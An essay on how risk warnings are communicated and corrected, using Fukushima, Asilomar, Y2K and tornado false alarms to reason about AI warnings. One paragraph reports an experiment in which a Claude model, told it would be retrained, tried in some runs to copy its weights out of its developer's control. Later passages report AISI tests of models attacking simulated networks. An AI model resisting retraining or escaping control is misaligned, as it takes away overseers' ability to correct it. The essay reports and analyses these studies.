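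By April the regulators had estimated the total release, which was far above the threshold for level 7 but only about a tenth of Chernobyl's. Most of it had escaped in March, and the plant was releasing much less by the day of the announcement. The nuclear rating described the whole accident so far, so it could rise after the danger had begun to fall. But news outlets ran headlines that Japan had raised the crisis to Chernobyl's level, and readers could naturally take this to mean that the plant was getting worse, just as a hurricane's move from category 3 to category 5 means that its wind has become stronger. Readers who knew that two levels stood for a hundredfold difference had even more reason to be frightened.

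The plant's owner, TEPCO, made the correction harder to trust by avoiding the word "meltdown" for about two months. In 2016 it admitted that its own manual defined a meltdown as damage to more than 5% of a reactor's core, and that its damage estimates had exceeded that figure within days of the tsunami. Lawyers who investigated found that the company's president had told staff not to use the word.

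A commission of the Japanese parliament concluded in 2012 that the Fukushima nuclear accident was man-made, and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. IAEA members had already agreed to review how well the International Nuclear Event Scale worked for communicating with the public. The United Nations' committee on radiation has since found no harm to residents' health that it could attribute directly to radiation exposure. However, the authorities have linked more than 2,000 deaths in Fukushima prefecture to the evacuation and its aftermath, through causes such as stress and interrupted medical care. The accident's rating of 7 described the amount of radioactive material released, so a nursing home couldn't use it to judge whether its patients would be safer leaving or staying.

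When OpenAI confirmed GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating in September 2026, the change was also largely in what the company knew. But with AI, it is harder to tell a change in the risk from a change in the measurement. A better estimate of how much radioactive material has left a reactor doesn't add to the amount, whereas a longer test can get better performance out of the same AI model, as AISI found with Claude Mythos Preview. Developers also release new versions under similar names, so a higher rating may mean a better test, a better model, or both.

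### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists asked what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped and infected people. Nobody knew, and Berg postponed the experiment.

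In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not naturally have. The other would join bacterial DNA to DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer. They acknowledged that their concern was about "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that the delay would mean giving up some worthwhile research.

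About 140 scientists, along with some lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the pause with graded precautions. They sorted experiments by estimated risk, from minimal to high, and matched each grade to a level of containment. Physical containment ranged from ordinary good laboratory practice to sealed rooms with airlocks. Biological containment meant using weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The participants thought a few experiments should not go ahead even under the strictest conditions. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into rules for the research it funded.

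Some of the public wanted tighter restrictions. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months. But evidence soon suggested that the experiments were less dangerous than feared. The standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut. NIH researchers put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria, exposed mice to them, and found that the viral DNA was far less infectious in bacteria than in the virus itself. The NIH relaxed its rules in stages from 1979.

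Decades of routine use of recombinant DNA have not produced the epidemics people feared. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA and signed the 1974 letter, later regretted the restrictions. Berg defended them, partly because he thought scientists had earned the public's trust by raising the problem themselves. The lack of an epidemic doesn't settle their disagreement, because Berg's case depends on what anyone could have known in 1974, and the letter wasn't alarmist by that standard. Others criticised Asilomar for leaving out biological weapons and wider ethical questions, and for letting scientists write the rules for their own work.

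People who want AI companies to pause often cite Asilomar, but the geneticists had several advantages. They could test a feared bacterium on mice in a sealed room. Researchers can run similarly contained tests of hacking, but they can't safely test human extinction on a small scale. The NIH could also withhold money from laboratories that broke its rules, and in 1974 no large industry depended on the technology. AI companies pay for much of their own research and compete for customers. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax some safeguards because a competitor has done so, whereas the NIH relaxed its rules as evidence about the hazard came in.

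### The year 2000 problem

Programmers had long stored years as two digits to save memory. In 2000, a computer that subtracted a birth year of 70 from a current year of 00 would get an age of −70. Programmers understood this fault and knew how to repair it, but they didn't know how many systems contained it or how far a failure in one system would spread to others.

The Canadian consultant Peter de Jager warned about the Year 2000 computer problem in a 1993 article called "Doomsday 2000". By the late 1990s governments were urging companies to make repairs, and less careful commentators were predicting that planes would fall from the sky and missiles would launch themselves. The official message changed as the repairs progressed, and by the end of 1999 many governments were fairly confident there would be no disaster, although much of the public still expected one.

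Repairing the year 2000 computer bug cost a few hundred billion dollars worldwide by most estimates. A United Nations-backed centre tracked countries' progress, and Russian and American officers sat together in Colorado to make sure that neither side mistook a computer fault for a missile attack. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, though an American spy satellite system was out of action for hours. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated pregnant women's ages, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome.

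An American Senate committee described the outcome as a crisis averted. Sceptics such as the economist John Quiggin pointed out that countries which had spent much less, including Italy, also had few problems. This is fair evidence that some of the money was wasted, but weaker evidence that the danger was imaginary, because those countries could use software that others had already repaired, and many relied less on old computer systems.

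New Year's Day 2000 would have been quiet if the Y2K repairs had worked, and also if there had been nothing to repair. The best way to tell which was true was to set a computer's clock forward before repairing it and record what broke. An engineer with that record could show a sceptic, for example, that a payroll system would have failed. The public rarely saw such records and judged the warning by what happened that night.

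Companies that use AI to find and fix software flaws should expect the same treatment. If Anthropic's partners patch thousands of flaws and few serious attacks follow, people will say that Mythos was never dangerous. Publishing details of the repaired flaws, with proof that attackers could have used them, would be a better answer than repeating the original warning. The comparison with the year 2000 problem is limited even for hacking, because attackers can look for another way in after a flaw is fixed, and date faults involved no attackers. It hardly applies to extinction, because the year 2000 problem had a known deadline and a known repair, whereas researchers agree on neither for superintelligence.

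### What false alarms do to later warnings

In Aesop's fable, villagers ignore a boy's warning about a real wolf because his earlier warnings were false. The best evidence on whether people behave like this comes from tornado warnings, because American forecasters issue many of them and check each one afterwards. The National Weather Service counts a warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area before the warning expires. The share of warnings that were false alarms, called the false-alarm ratio, was 74% over a five-year period, according to *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015).

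The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, allowing for other differences between the storms and the places they hit. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of tornado warnings were false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%, depending on how the economists defined the area and the period.

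The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* quotes the meteorologist James Spann, who has no doubt that false alarms cost lives in 2011, when almost 80% of tornado warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, were false. But Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe who took shelter. Tornadoes may be harder to detect in some places, which could cause both more false alarms and more deaths there even if everyone obeyed every warning.

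Trainor and colleagues studied behaviour more directly by interviewing people within a month of a tornado warning. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have done anything to protect themselves. The effect implies that if 60% of people acted in one county, about 55% would act in a similar county with a ratio ten percentage points higher. The researchers urge "significant caution" about this result.

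They also asked people to rate how frequent false alarms were in their area from 1 to 10, and 64.8% chose 1 or 2, although the official false alarm ratio was above 50% in most areas. The actual ratio in a county did not predict how frequent its residents thought false alarms were. This doesn't fit the fable, in which the villagers stop listening because they know the boy has been wrong. It's hard to see how false alarms could discourage people who haven't noticed them, unless people form habits without keeping count or something else about those counties explains the result.

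Other studies find weaker effects or none. Four later surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States found no link between a county's false-alarm ratio and whether people protected themselves. Trainor and colleagues also cite earlier research on hurricanes and floods that found no crying-wolf effect. False alarms may lead to some deaths, but most people don't seem to stop listening to warnings.

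If tornado forecasters wait for stronger evidence before each warning, they will raise fewer false alarms, but they will also miss more tornadoes and give people less time to shelter. A warning that is usually wrong can still be worth obeying, because half an hour in a basement is a minor inconvenience compared with being killed.

The same reasoning applies to an honest warning about an unlikely disaster. Suppose a researcher warns of ten separate dangers from AI and correctly gives each a 10% chance of happening. On average, nine of them won't happen, and there is a 35% chance that none will. People who remember the warnings but not the 10% will call this a terrible record, even though the estimates were correct.

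Tornado research applies only partly to AI. A tornado warning proves right or wrong within an hour, and people who ignore one may hear another next month. Nobody can check a warning of extinction within the next decade until the decade has passed. The research is probably more relevant to warnings about cyberattacks, because those warnings are frequent and investigators can check them.

### Trains, electricity and the end of the world

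At a New York Times conference in December 2024, the investor Sarah Guo dismissed fears that AI could destroy humanity, on the grounds that everything "from trains to electricity" had once seemed like the end of the world. Her own examples don't support that claim. If it were true, fear of AI would look like the latest in a series of false alarms.

Victorian doctors speculated in medical journals that the speed and shaking of trains could injure the brain and drive passengers mad, and newspapers wrote about madmen in railway carriages. These fears, which look silly now, were only about passengers and the people who sat near them. An AI safety supporter searched the internet for apocalyptic fears about electricity and found none, although such a search could easily miss a nineteenth-century sermon.

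People's fears about electricity were often reasonable. In 1889 John Feeks, who repaired telegraph lines in New York, touched a wire that should have carried a low voltage. The current killed him in front of a crowd, and his body hung in the wires for most of an hour. New Yorkers demanded that the companies bury their cables. At the time, Thomas Edison was promoting his own direct current and campaigning against the alternating current his competitors sold. His campaign is a good reason to ask who gains from a warning, although AI companies, unlike Edison, often warn about their own products.

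In 2008 opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, went to court in Hawaii to stop it, claiming that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists had strong evidence against this, because for billions of years cosmic rays have struck the Earth and other bodies with more energy than the collider can produce, and the Earth has survived. AI researchers have no comparably reassuring argument, and many who answered the AI Impacts surveys took the risk of extinction seriously.

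Sceptics could make the more modest claim that experts often exaggerate the harm from new technologies. The doctors who worried about railway madness were experts too, so experts' worry about AI doesn't settle whether it is dangerous. But anyone can pick examples that suit their side. Asbestos, leaded petrol and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer all did more harm than most of their early users expected. To find out whether false alarm or false reassurance is more common, a historian would have to choose the technologies before looking at how each turned out.

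### Whether AI researchers have already cried wolf

At the same conference, the journalist Kevin Roose said people were discounting warnings about AI because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". This counts against the people who gave the warnings only if they predicted that those systems would end the world. OpenAI, for example, worried only that GPT-2 might be misused.

People can propose strict rules against a disaster they don't expect, just as they insure houses they don't expect to burn down, but critics often treat such proposals as predictions. In 2023 the Future Society, a policy non-profit, proposed heavy duties for developers of models trained with between 10<sup>23</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They would have to withdraw any model they couldn't prove "absolutely trustworthy". By one estimate, Meta's Llama 2, which anyone could download,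 was already above the lower limit. The proposal didn't predict that such models would cause a catastrophe. But a threshold that covers models already in ordinary use, with no visible disaster, makes later thresholds harder to take seriously.

Other warnings are hard to prove wrong because they allow a long time or set no date. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to become smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, so his forecast cannot be shown to be wrong until 2043. Eliezer Yudkowsky has repeatedly declined to give dates, which may be honest, because he may not know them. But the passage of time cannot disprove a warning without a date, so sceptics can fairly ask what else would count against it.

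In 2023, some people who feared extinction worried that they had gotten the public's attention too early. If people saw only useful products and smaller harms from AI by 2028, they might laugh at the next warning just as the danger became real. Others replied that AI would improve so visibly that nobody would think the concern had been foolish. After the break-ins of 2026, the second group looks closer to the truth, though those attacks don't show that extinction is likely.

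Condensed versions of experiments can do more damage than cautious forecasts. In December 2024 researchers reported an experiment in which they led a Claude model to believe that its developer would retrain it against its existing values. In some runs the model tried to copy itself out of the company's control. A popular social media account told readers that Claude had been caught trying to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, and that they and everyone they loved might soon be dead. The post didn't mention that the researchers had set up the situation. Readers needed that context to know whether this had happened in a test or in the world, though one defender argued that every summary omits context. People who later found out had reason to distrust the next report.

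### How to revise a warning

Speakers can make a later correction easier by saying in advance that their advice may change. When ministers said that beef was safe, they could have added that they would reconsider if another species caught the disease from food. The cat's death in 1990 would then have been a planned reason to review the advice, rather than an embarrassment they had to explain away. The geneticists did better because they presented their pause as temporary, so relaxing the rules didn't look like an admission that their concern had been foolish.

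Stating what would change a warning also helps with the evidence dilemma, since a government can act early on weak evidence and commit to loosening the rule if the danger doesn't appear. Outsiders must be able to check for themselves whether the condition is met, as with a developer's conditions for releasing a model.

Every warning about AI needs a date, because models improve within months and old warnings keep circulating. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its December network. The prediction had a clear time limit, so everyone could see when it failed. The failure was awkward for the institute but useful to readers, who learned that its forecasters had underestimated progress.

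A speaker who corrects a statement about risk should explain whether the facts changed or the assessment did. In April 2011 Japan's regulators could have begun, "We are raising the rating because we now know how much escaped in March, but the plant is releasing far less today." If the speaker's earlier reasoning was wrong, the speaker should admit that too. Otherwise people may assume, as many did about BSE, that the speaker knew all along.

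People also need to be told when a tornado warning was a false alarm, and why. Trainor and colleagues point out that the National Weather Service has no formal way to do this. When they asked people to define a false alarm, 35.2% described a warning without good cause, and some thought that forecasters had lied to them. A short message could explain that rotation in the cloud had justified the warning even though no tornado formed. Nobody knows how much that would help, but people would at least have a reason for the warning instead of a guess about the forecaster's motives.

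AISI's test of company networks has already required this kind of revision. In April a careful writer could have published: "As of April 2026, an AI model has taken over a small simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, after testers told it to attack. The network had no active defenders. This warning will change if a model beats a better-defended network." In May a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. That didn't meet the condition for changing the warning, so the writer could have just added the result.

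The December test did meet it: "Update, December 2026: newer models can do more. GPT-6.2 Astra took over a harder simulated network in all 12 runs, with its safeguards switched off. That network had automated protection but no security team to respond." Here the facts changed because a new model was more capable.

A later correction might be of the other kind. If AISI repeats the December test without the misconfigured router and the same models succeed less often, journalists could report that AI has become less dangerous. The accurate correction would be that the first test was easier than its designers intended and the models have not become weaker.
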